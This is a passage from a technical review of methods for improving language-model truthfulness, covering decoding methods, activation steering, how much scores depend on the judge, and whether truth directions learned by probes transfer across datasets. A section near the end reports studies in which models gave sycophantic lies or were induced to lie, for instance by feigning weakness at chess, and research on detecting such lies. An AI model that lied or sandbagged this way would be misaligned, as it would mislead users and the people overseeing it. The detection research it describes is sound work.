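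*Listen to the Layers* does test written answers, with DoLa as a baseline for a different method. The study used the upper half of the layers for every model, without searching over other ranges. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers and was told not to count refusals as wrong. The prompt for the tested models again included "I have no comment" as a suggested reply. The combined score here is the product of the truthful and informative percentages. Each cell gives the result with greedy decoding (for MC1, the unmodified model), then with DoLa.

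| Model | Combined score | Refusals | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.8 → 44.1 | 13.5 → 16.8 | 39.4 → 38.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.9 → 48.7 | 20.3 → 20.8 | 45.7 → 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 → 32.1 | 6.0 → 30.5 | 38.3 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.7 → 27.5 | 22.5 → 54.5 | 39.8 → 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.2 → 34.3 | 18.8 → 43.5 | 42.7 → 23.4 |

Refusals rose slightly on the Llama model, but they don't account for its gain. Without them, the share of truthful answers still rises from 61% to about 66%, and the share of informative answers from 66% to 74%. The gain may still be partly chance. The study reports using all 817 questions, but every truthful and refusal percentage for greedy decoding and DoLa is a multiple of 0.25, which suggests it used only 400. With that many questions, a rise of under six points in truthful answers is not far beyond random variation.

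DoLa does much worse on Qwen models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share of truthful answers from 57.5% to 72.8%, but this gain is misleading because refusals became five times as common. Among the remaining answers, informativeness fell from 79% to 63%. DoLa also lowered Qwen2.5-14B's exact-match score on Natural Questions from 48% to 39%, and CodeLlama-7B's success rate on programming problems from 32% to 14%. A search over layers might have avoided some of these drops, but Da Silva and colleagues did search and still found losses on both Qwen 2 models.

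Yu and colleagues tested DoLa on the same Llama and Mistral models and got larger open-ended gains. Their combined scores rose from 37.3% to 52.6% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 59.8% to 71.2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where *Listen to the Layers* found a small loss. The two studies also differ on the source of the Llama gain. In Yu and colleagues' test, truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1% while informative ones rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, probably because the model refused less often. The two studies used different judges, and Yu and colleagues chose the better of two layer buckets.

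Any open-ended gain on this Llama model is puzzling if its early layer's prediction is as flat as Yu and colleagues measured, because subtracting a nearly flat prediction should change a choice only when two tokens are almost tied. One possible cause is the repetition penalty that Chuang and colleagues recommend with DoLa, which Yu and colleagues also used. It lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In common implementations, these include tokens in the prompt, which contains the refusal phrase. If greedy decoding ran without the penalty, the penalty alone could have reduced refusals under DoLa. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty would test this.

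## Do the methods help instruction-tuned models, and how much of the gain is measurement?

Studies of DoLa on instruction-tuned models disagree, but they use different judges, prompts and baselines, so it is hard to know how much of any gain comes from the method. Sun designed a study to separate the method's effect from the effects of these choices. It covers 15 methods, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three benchmarks (TruthfulQA, the question-answering part of HaluEval, and TriviaQA), though not every combination. Most results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An extended version later used more judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to evaluate stored answers, and qualified several of the original claims.

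### The six controls

Each control guards against a different way of mistaking something else for a gain in truthfulness:

1. Some methods have a small component that needs training. Sun trained these on 512 HaluEval examples, so that they couldn't gain by memorising answers to TruthfulQA questions.
2. Sun had more than one judge mark some of the answers and varied the wording of the judge's instructions, in case a gain reflected one judge's preferences.
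3. Sun compared the methods with ordinary sampling at a low temperature and with top-p sampling, which picks only among the most probable tokens. These cost nothing, so a more complicated method should beat them.
4. Separate scores for short answers, and for questions that greedy decoding did not refuse, help show whether a method only made the model more talkative.
5. Confidence intervals show how much a result could vary by chance. Sun drew new sets of questions at random from the original set 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time.
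6. Sun repeated the greedy run with three random seeds, which gave scores of 59%, 61% and 58% on 100 questions. A gain of two points on that many questions is no larger than the variation between repeats.

A method can appear to help only because a baseline is missing. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* tested models that take images, comparing a contrastive method with sampling and greedy decoding. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of image descriptions that mentioned an invented object was 31.2% with sampling, 28.8% with the contrastive method and 22.8% with greedy decoding. Comparing the method only with sampling would have shown an improvement, even though greedy decoding did better.

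### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, marked as both truthful and informative. Each row compares a method with greedy decoding on the same questions. TRACE-LD, the learned adapter, is a small network that takes the model's internal state as input and adds a correction to the logits. In self-critique, the model writes an answer and then revises it. In chain-of-thought, the model is prompted to reason before answering.

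| Method | Questions | Greedy | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, best of seven layer settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding, strength 0.5 | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| ITI, best strength | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 100 | 59.0 | 61.0 | +2.0 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| Learned adapter | 100 | 59.0 | 60.0 | +1.0 |
| Learned adapter | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
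| Self-critique | 100 | 59.0 | 71.0 | +12.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |

None of the older decoding methods beat greedy decoding, and all seven DoLa settings scored between 58% and 60%, below the baseline of about 61%. But most of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance with this number of questions. When two methods answer the same questions, the difference between their scores depends only on the questions where one succeeds and the other fails. If a method wins W of N questions and loses L, the difference is (W − L)/N, with a standard error of about √(W + L)/N. On the full benchmark, the learned adapter won 72 questions and lost 88, a difference of −2.0 points with a standard error of 1.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +1.

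The adapter therefore changed the verdict on about a fifth of the questions. For a method that changes a similar share, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 points with 817 questions, ±6 with 200 and ±9 with 100. By this estimate, DoLa's true effect could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 5, and ITI's from a loss of 11 to a gain of 7. The seven DoLa settings are not independent tests, because they share the same questions and baseline. The small gain from a lower temperature could also be chance, even on the full benchmark.

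Sun gives 4.8 points as the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, but applies that figure to the full benchmark in one place and to 200 questions in another. The win and loss counts suggest that 4.8 is roughly right for the full benchmark and that the figure for 200 questions is closer to nine. Even so, the results make it unlikely that DoLa or ITI, as Sun implemented them, gives this model gains close to the 12 to 33 points Sun cites from the original papers.

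Small tests remain common. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports more truthful answers from two models, but it used only 81 TruthfulQA questions, some to build the steering vector and the rest to test it. If half were used for testing, the margin of error would be about ±14 points.

Sun had to reimplement DoLa and ITI because DoLa's official code doesn't support Llama 3. The DoLa result agrees with Da Silva and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, but the ITI result is less certain. Sun lists intervention strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, whereas the original paper used 15. If the two scales match, all of Sun's interventions were weaker than the original. A strength of 1 worked best in Sun's tests, so a stronger intervention might not have helped, but the result is still weak evidence about ITI at its original strength.

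Self-critique's gain may have fallen from +12.0 to +3.1 partly because the first 100 questions were unusually favourable. The wording of the revision prompt also matters. On the same 200 questions, the prompt from the full benchmark run scored 65.5%, while another prompt that asked the model to criticise and revise its answer scored 73.5%, as did one that only asked for a rewrite.

### What stronger contrast does

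As on LLaMA-33B, contrastive decoding made answers more truthful but less informative. At a strength of 0.5, it raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93% but lowered the share of informative answers from 69% to 61%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell slightly.

Sun also varied the strength from 0.1 to 2.0. As it increased, informativeness fell from 76% to 42%, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Truthfulness was 84% at the weakest setting and 93% at the strongest, no higher than at 0.5. Compared with greedy decoding, the strongest setting gave 27 fewer false answers per 100 questions, but also 19 fewer that were both truthful and informative. That number should rise if contrast brings out knowledge that the model normally fails to use. The pattern looks more like a shift towards noncommittal answers,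 which replace right answers as well as wrong ones.

The weakest setting may be an exception, since it scored 66%, seven points above greedy decoding's 59%. That difference is within the margin of error if Sun ran the whole sweep on the same 100 questions. Still, the 2.0-point loss in the table isn't contrastive decoding's best result, whereas the table shows DoLa and ITI with their best settings.

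### The learned adapter on other benchmarks

On HaluEval, the adapter lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 5.8 points, from 36.6% to 30.8%, on 500 questions. The drop is probably too large to be chance, and it is surprising because Sun had trained the adapter on HaluEval examples. The model's TriviaQA score fell by 1.4 points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the adapter raised the TruthfulQA score by 3.9 points and lowered the other two scores by less than a point each.

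Sun found that the adapter changed the chosen token at 15.3% of 2,946 positions. The changes were spread evenly through the answers, and more than half were to function words such as articles and prepositions. The adapter has a gate that should switch it on when there is a risk of error, but the gate was almost always fully open. It had apparently not learned to find the words that decide whether an answer is true. Sun also trained 43 versions with different settings, and their scores were all within four points of each other.

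The check for refusals is consistent with some of the DoLa results. On 200 questions, the adapter scored 0.5 points above greedy decoding. When Sun left out the 15 questions that the model had refused under greedy decoding, the adapter scored 2.7 points below greedy decoding. The adapter cut refusals from 7.5% to 1.0%, which could account for the small gain, though the margin of error on each difference is about ten points.

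### How much depends on the judge

For the extended version, Sun scored the same answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions with different judges. The last two columns give the change from greedy decoding in percentage points.

| Judge | Greedy score (%) | Learned adapter | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, original marks | 61.1 | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, run again | 63.2 | +1.0 | not tested |
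| Qwen-235B | 50.6 | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | −2.3 | −3.9 |

The greedy score for the same answers is more than 20 points lower with the last judge than with the first, a larger difference than the gain reported for most methods. The adapter's effect was not clearly more than chance with any judge, and it even changed sign when the same judge scored the same answers again. The only consistent result across judges was a small loss of informativeness, between 2.2 and 4.4 points.

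Self-critique is a harder case, because the original judge found a statistically significant gain and GPT-6 Astra a significant loss. Nearly all of the disagreement concerns revisions that were longer than the first answer:

| Judge | 382 shorter revisions | 408 longer revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, original marks | −1.0 | +7.1 |
| Qwen-235B | +1.6 | +4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | −7.4 |

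The experiment allowed the model up to 128 tokens for its first answer and 256 for the revision, so 595 of the 817 first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. A lenient judge may reward a revision for finishing the answer. Sun hypothesises that a strict judge may penalise it because each extra claim could be wrong. Some longer revisions also contained phrases such as "Here is the revised answer", and the data can't separate the effects of length, completeness and wording. A fairer test would give both answers the same token limit.

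No human marked these answers, so it is unclear which judge is right. GPT-6 Astra is by far the most capable of the three, which is some reason to trust it more. But Qwen-235B and GPT-6 Astra gave the same truthfulness mark to only about 74% of the answers in the adapter comparison, so the newer judges don't form a consensus against the original one.

The score also depends on the judge's instructions. The same 100 greedy answers scored 83% with a detailed marking scheme, 80% with yes-or-no questions and 76% when the judge was told to be strict. Sun's first version reported that Qwen-235B had scored the adapter 21 points below greedy decoding on 100 questions. That figure deserves little weight, because Sun could not recover the complete records behind it and the same judge found a loss of only 1.5 points on the full benchmark.

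Differences between papers can be even larger. Sun reports that 76.1% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's greedy answers were both truthful and informative. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-5-mini to judge a model also named Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the judge marked only 22.65% of the unmodified model's answers as informative. The model's combined score, a product of two percentages, was 17.2%. The prompts may also have differed. A steering method that nearly doubles a score of 17% would not necessarily improve a model that scores 76% under other conditions.

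*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) also reports that the combined score rose by about 17% on Llama-3-8B, using a pair of judges fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. Without scores from a second pair, it is hard to tell how much of that rise depends on the choice of judges.

### Training on the test questions

In an early run, Sun trained the learned adapter on data that overlapped with 27.2% of the TruthfulQA test questions, and it gained 7.5 points. When trained on HaluEval instead, the adapter gained only 1.0 point, and on the full benchmark it lost 2.0. The adapter in the first run had probably memorised answers.

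A follow-up experiment doesn't support this. Sun trained a simpler adapter that uses only the logits on different amounts of TruthfulQA data and tested it on 200 questions. Greedy decoding scored 61.0%.

| Training data | Overlap with test questions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0% | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA, other questions | 0% | 62.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 5% | 61.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 15% | 60.5 |
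| TruthfulQA | 27% | 59.5 |

The score went down as the overlap increased, the opposite of what we would expect if memorising answers raised it. But all five scores are within three points of each other, well within the margin of error for 200 questions, so the experiment doesn't show that overlap does harm either. The extended version acknowledges that these figures don't isolate an effect of contamination in the full adapter. Separating training and test questions is still sensible, but the study gives no reliable estimate of how much overlap inflates a score. Overlap of this kind also can't explain ITI's original gains, which came from questions kept out of training.

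### Is it better just to ask?

The obvious alternative to changing the decoding method is to change the prompt. In Sun's study, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score on 200 TruthfulQA questions by 12.0 points, well beyond the likely margin of error. It also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TriviaQA score from 75.6% to 81.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score rose by 16.0 points on TriviaQA but fell by 0.6 on TruthfulQA. The first version of the study also reported gains of 19 to 30 points on HaluEval. The extended version omits these results because the prompted runs covered fewer questions than the greedy runs.

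The largest TruthfulQA gain, 19.1 points on all 817 questions, came from a prompt that told the model to act as a fact-checker and examine common beliefs. Sun excludes this prompt from the main comparison because it comes close to telling the model what TruthfulQA is about.

Two doubts remain about the other chain-of-thought results. First, Sun no longer has the answers, so no other judge can mark them. Self-critique's gain reversed when GPT-6 Astra was the judge, and chain-of-thought's might shrink too. Second, reasoning may not be the cause of the gain. A concise version, which told the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, scored 75.0% with answers less than half as long as greedy decoding's, so the gain can't come only from longer answers. But this prompt also asks for a short, complete answer, while most of the greedy answers in the full benchmark run broke off mid-sentence,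 so some of the gain may come from completing the answer. A prompt that asked only for one or two sentences would show how much the reasoning adds.

An independent comparison found much smaller differences. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing the layer and strength on separate questions. On TruthfulQA, the model had to pick the true answer from two options. It was right 66% of the time by default, 73% with a one-sentence instruction to select the factually correct answer, and between 61% and 69% with steering. On TriviaQA, the default and the instruction both scored 52%, and steering scored between 38% and 51%. None of the steering methods beat the instruction on either benchmark, but each score has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so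 the instruction's lead on TruthfulQA could be chance.

Guardieiro and colleagues also checked 14 earlier steering papers and found that only five had compared their method with a plain instruction. The three papers on truthfulness had not, though one of them, the ITI paper, had compared ITI with worked examples in the prompt.

Prompting has a clearer lead over steering when the aim is to make a model talk about a given concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of getting two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models to work 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. A judge marked each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is low if any of them is low. On average, prompting scored 0.894 and the best steering method 0.543. Steering with the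 difference between means, which CAA and the stronger version of ITI use, scored 0.239, and steering with a probe's direction scored 0.098.

Later work has narrowed this gap. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes a model's internal state strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ITI and CAA steer with equal strength at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's uneven effect, and it beat prompting on one set of *AxBench* concepts for each model, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was also unfair to sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many separate features. With better-chosen features, these came close to the performance of a standard form of fine-tuning.

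A model can mention a bridge whenever a prompt asks it to, which is very different from getting a fact right. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether steering can make answers more truthful. But they show that a new method can compare well with other steering methods and still lose to a prompt, so a truthfulness paper should include a prompting baseline.

### Has instruction tuning already captured the gain?

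Sun suggests that instruction tuning may already provide most of the gain that decoding methods can offer, and that the remaining errors need reasoning to correct. This would explain why DoLa and ITI helped models that started at 25% to 33% but not one that started at 61%. Sun says the experiments don't test this idea, and there are reasons to doubt it.

Instruction-tuned models still have room to improve. About four in ten of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's greedy answers failed on at least one count, and changing the prompt seems to have fixed many of them. Some older instruction-tuned models also gained from decoding methods, including Vicuna with ITI and Llama-2-7B-Chat with induce-then-contrast decoding.

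Zhan and colleagues ran ITI on both base and instruction-tuned models, which allows a more direct comparison. Their method, REAL, changes how ITI chooses its heads. It trains a small network on each head's outputs and ranks the heads by how well the network separates true from false answers. The network can detect patterns that ITI's linear probes miss. REAL also steers the higher-ranked heads more strongly. The table gives MC1 percentages on TruthfulQA.

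| Model | Type | Unmodified | ITI | ITI with REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Base | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Tuned | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Tuned | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tuned | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tuned | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

ITI made both the base and instruction-tuned Qwen models worse, so instruction tuning can't fully explain its failure there. Zhan and colleagues suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, a design in newer models in which several attention heads share part of their computation. The same basic method with better-chosen heads raised the score on every model, including the tuned ones.

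These gains are somewhat uncertain. Zhan and colleagues chose the heads and directions using TruthfulQA questions and tested them on 409 others from the same benchmark, so the method may have learned the benchmark's style of answer. A gain of about four points is also close to the margin of error for 409 questions. The unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat scored nine points lower in their tests than in those by Zhang and colleagues, which may make its gain look larger than it is.

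The models where the methods fail tend to be newer as well as instruction-tuned, and they have different designs and training data. To separate these possible causes, one would have to run the same method on the base and tuned versions of several models, search equally hard for good settings on each, and have the same judges mark the written answers.

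## Does a truth direction learned on one dataset hold on another?

Most of the steering results so far come from directions learned on TruthfulQA and tested on other TruthfulQA questions. To work on questions about medicine or tax law, the same direction would have to represent truth itself rather than TruthfulQA's style of answer.

A truth direction learned on one dataset can rank true answers below false ones on another. Suppose an internal state has two numbers, one that rises with truth and one that rises with caution. In dataset A, true answers tend to be hedged, so they differ from false ones by (1, 2) on average, and this difference becomes the truth direction. In dataset B, the true answers are exact names and dates and the false ones are vague, so the average difference is (1, −1). Along A's direction, B's true answers score 1 lower than its false ones (1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1), so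 a probe would wrongly rank them as less truthful. Steering with (1, 2) would mainly make answers more cautious, and in B caution is typical of false answers.

### Accuracy and AUROC

To test for transfer, researchers train a probe on some datasets and evaluate it on others. Some studies report accuracy, the share of statements the probe labels correctly, which depends on the threshold score above which the probe calls a statement true. Others report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC needs no threshold. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a fully reversed ranking.

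Accuracy and AUROC can disagree sharply on new data. Suppose a probe labels a statement true if it scores above 0, but a new topic raises every score, so that two true statements score 6 and 7 and two false ones score 3 and 4. The probe labels all four true, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1. AUROC is more relevant for steering because a steering vector has no threshold.

### Training on many datasets

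The best evidence for a shared direction comes from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen et al., 2024). The hyperplane is the flat boundary between true and false, at right angles to a truth direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which ITI also changes, and tested them on eight datasets of short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completions. The table gives the average accuracy on those eight.

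| Training data | Linear classifier | Difference between means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The same 41, plus training examples from the eight | 79.1 | 71.6 |

The probes trained only on TruthfulQA reached accuracies of 82.3% and 77.1% on held-out TruthfulQA questions. On other datasets, they did worse than asking the model whether an answer was correct, which scored 63.3%. TruthfulQA may be an unusually bad training source because its false answers are meant to sound likely, whereas in most datasets the true answer is the likelier one. A probe trained on it could therefore learn to favour unlikely-sounding answers.

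Pooling the datasets recovered 15 of the 25 points between the classifier's worst and best results. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The difference between means, computed on the pooled data, reached 77.1% on Mistral-7B and 73.9% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, although asking Llama-2-13B-Chat directly scored almost as well, at 72.7%.

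Two things could have skewed these numbers. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so part of the fall to 51% could be a threshold problem like the one described above. They also had GPT-4 write wrong answers for datasets that had none, such as TriviaQA, and a probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's style. That style can't explain all of the transfer, because the pooled difference between means also scored 73% on StoryCloze and 71% on COPA, which come with their own wrong answers. But those two datasets ask for the most sensible continuation of a story or situation, so the shared direction may reflect whether an answer fits the context more than whether it is true.

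A separate replication on Llama-2-13B-Chat found that even probes trained on one dataset can transfer well. It built about 1,500 probes by combining eight construction methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, then compared each probe's accuracy on a dataset it was not trained on with that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From the middle layers onward, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy, and the one that transferred best reached 93%.

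That measure can overstate transfer on hard datasets. If the best probe is right 60% of the time when choosing between two answers, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, which is 83% of the probe's accuracy. The datasets came from three earlier papers, and transfer was better among datasets from the same paper, so shared formatting probably helped.

### Where transfer breaks down

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the task while keeping the required knowledge the same. Their factual statements are all about which country a city is in. The simplest have the form "The city of Paris is in France", and others add a negation, join two facts with "and", or state how many cities in a list are in a given country. Another set contains sums with one to three operations. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion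 parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

Whether a direction transfers depends on the layer. A probe trained on the simplest statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. In these early layers, the probe may be detecting little more than whether the city and country belong together. If they do, the statement is true without "not" and false with it. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both simple and negated statements. Studies that look at only one layer can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure on negation in earlier probes.

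Truth is harder to decode in tasks that need intermediate steps. Probes could detect it in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for counting cities in longer lists. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the model's internal state contained some information that the direction learned on the easier task did not capture. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues note that the harder statements are also longer, so length could account for some of the loss.

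Instructions also changed the directions. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Adding the question also improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but averaged 0.96 with it.

*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why a truth direction learned on one dataset may not hold on another. A model computes its internal state to predict the next token, so the state mixes truth with a lot of information about the topic. Asking the model whether a statement is correct makes truth a larger part of what the state contains. The paper tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with true and false statements on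 six topics, such as animals, companies and inventions. The cosine similarity between two topics' truth directions ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 without the question and from 0.73 to 0.85 with it.

Adding a question to the prompt raised the average accuracy of a difference-between-means probe on unseen topics from 55.7% to 75.2%. The exact wording mattered less than including a question, since ten different wordings gave between 69% and 77%. A probe trained on statements without "not" scored 49% on negated ones, and adding the question raised this only to 55%. The question helped a small neural network more, raising its accuracy from 49% to 73%.

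It is unclear whether this improvement would carry over to steering. ITI and CAA act while the model writes an ordinary answer, when it has not just been asked to check a statement. The nearly perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found suggest that a vector built from states after such a request might have little to do with truth while the model writes an ordinary answer.

### Mistakes and lies

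Truth directions also transfer poorly from plain statements to some kinds of lie. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But these probes scored about 0.55, close to guessing, on sycophantic lies, where the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

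Post-training seems to be one reason probes transfer poorly to sycophantic lies. Probes trained on four of the statement types scored 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, including the lies, and it did well on all of them.

Anthropic published a less encouraging result in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, for example by pretending to be bad at chess or defending a client in a public relations role. They counted an answer as a possible lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, training on half of the kinds of lie and testing on the other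 half.

Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but AUROC reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help. Detectors generalised mainly between similar settings, such as two in which a model falsely claimed to lack an ability. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check them.

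This study is about detecting lies with fine-tuned detectors, not steering a model away from errors. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas a truth direction has to rely on the internal states the model already produces. Also, a model that lies has given a different answer elsewhere, while one that is mistaken may have no better answer to recover. Still, the result shows that a detector can be nearly perfect on familiar data and have learned mostly the surface form of that data.

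### What an angle between directions shows

Some researchers use geometric evidence to argue that tasks do not share a truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that directions from different tasks were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on a mixture of all the other tasks did much worse than probes trained on the target task, and no weighted sum of the other tasks' directions could match the target-task probes.

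Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also found that directions from different benchmarks were mostly close to perpendicular. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no two directions from ARC (a set of school science questions), MMLU and TruthfulQA had a cosine similarity above 0.31. The researchers also used each direction to pick the ready-made answer that scored highest along it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

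| Direction learned on | Tested on | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| ARC | MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| ARC | MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| ARC | HellaSwag (sentence completion) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| ARC | TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

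The style of the answers probably explains much of the large gains in the last row. With a direction learned on the same benchmark, Llama-3.2-1B chose the right answer to 45% of the ARC questions but about 76% of the TruthfulQA questions. Such a small model is unlikely to know that much more about common misconceptions than about school science. TruthfulQA's answers contain surface cues that a direction could pick up, and most of the gain disappears when the direction is learned on ARC instead.

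The table also shows that nearly perpendicular directions can transfer. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and MMLU biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on MMLU biology by 20 points. (The MMLU direction itself was noisy, because it came from very few examples.)

Ying and colleagues explain why cosine similarity can mislead. It treats every dimension equally, but their data varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. They propose a measure that takes this into account:

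w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the internal states in the test data, which records how much they vary and in which directions. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data.

Suppose an internal state has two independent numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Two probes use the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3), which are largely opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.8. But the second number hardly varies, so the probes' scores are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998.

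The new measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for cosine similarity. The high figure is partly expected, because the measure uses the test data and a probe already trained for it. If that probe is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores closely follow its scores must also do well. The measure therefore can't be used to predict whether a direction will work on a new task. But the result shows that small cosine similarities alone are weak evidence against a shared direction.

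### Do the two sides disagree about the facts?

The two sides differ largely on how much transfer is enough to call a direction universal. Both find that probes trained on simple facts often work on other simple facts, and that probes trained on one narrow dataset often fail on distant tasks. The pooled classifier's 69% accuracy is well above guessing but well below the 79% it reached with training examples from the test datasets. A reader could fairly take this as evidence for a shared direction or as evidence that much of the signal is specific to each task.

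The studies really disagree only about whether training on more kinds of data helps with unseen kinds. Liu and colleagues found a large benefit, Hopkins and colleagues found none, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* still found large losses. However, Liu and colleagues mostly labelled answers supplied by a dataset, whereas the other two studies examined the models' own mistakes or lies. Liu and colleagues also pooled 41 datasets, while *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* had only six other tasks to draw on. No study seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

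A probe can also separate true from false on every dataset in its training mixture when those datasets share no truth direction. Suppose an internal state has three numbers, and truth raises only the first in one dataset and only the second in another. The direction (1, 1, 0) separates true from false in both, but fails on a third dataset where truth raises only the third number. Success on unseen tasks, which the pooled probes achieved to some extent, is therefore better evidence for a shared direction than success on all the training datasets.

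### From a probe to a steering vector

A direction that transfers well as a probe may still steer poorly. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) in the earlier example rank statements almost identically, but adding them to an internal state moves the second number in opposite ways, far outside its normal range. The model's answer might depend on that number even though the probe's score hardly does. Separately, a model may not use a signal that a probe can detect.

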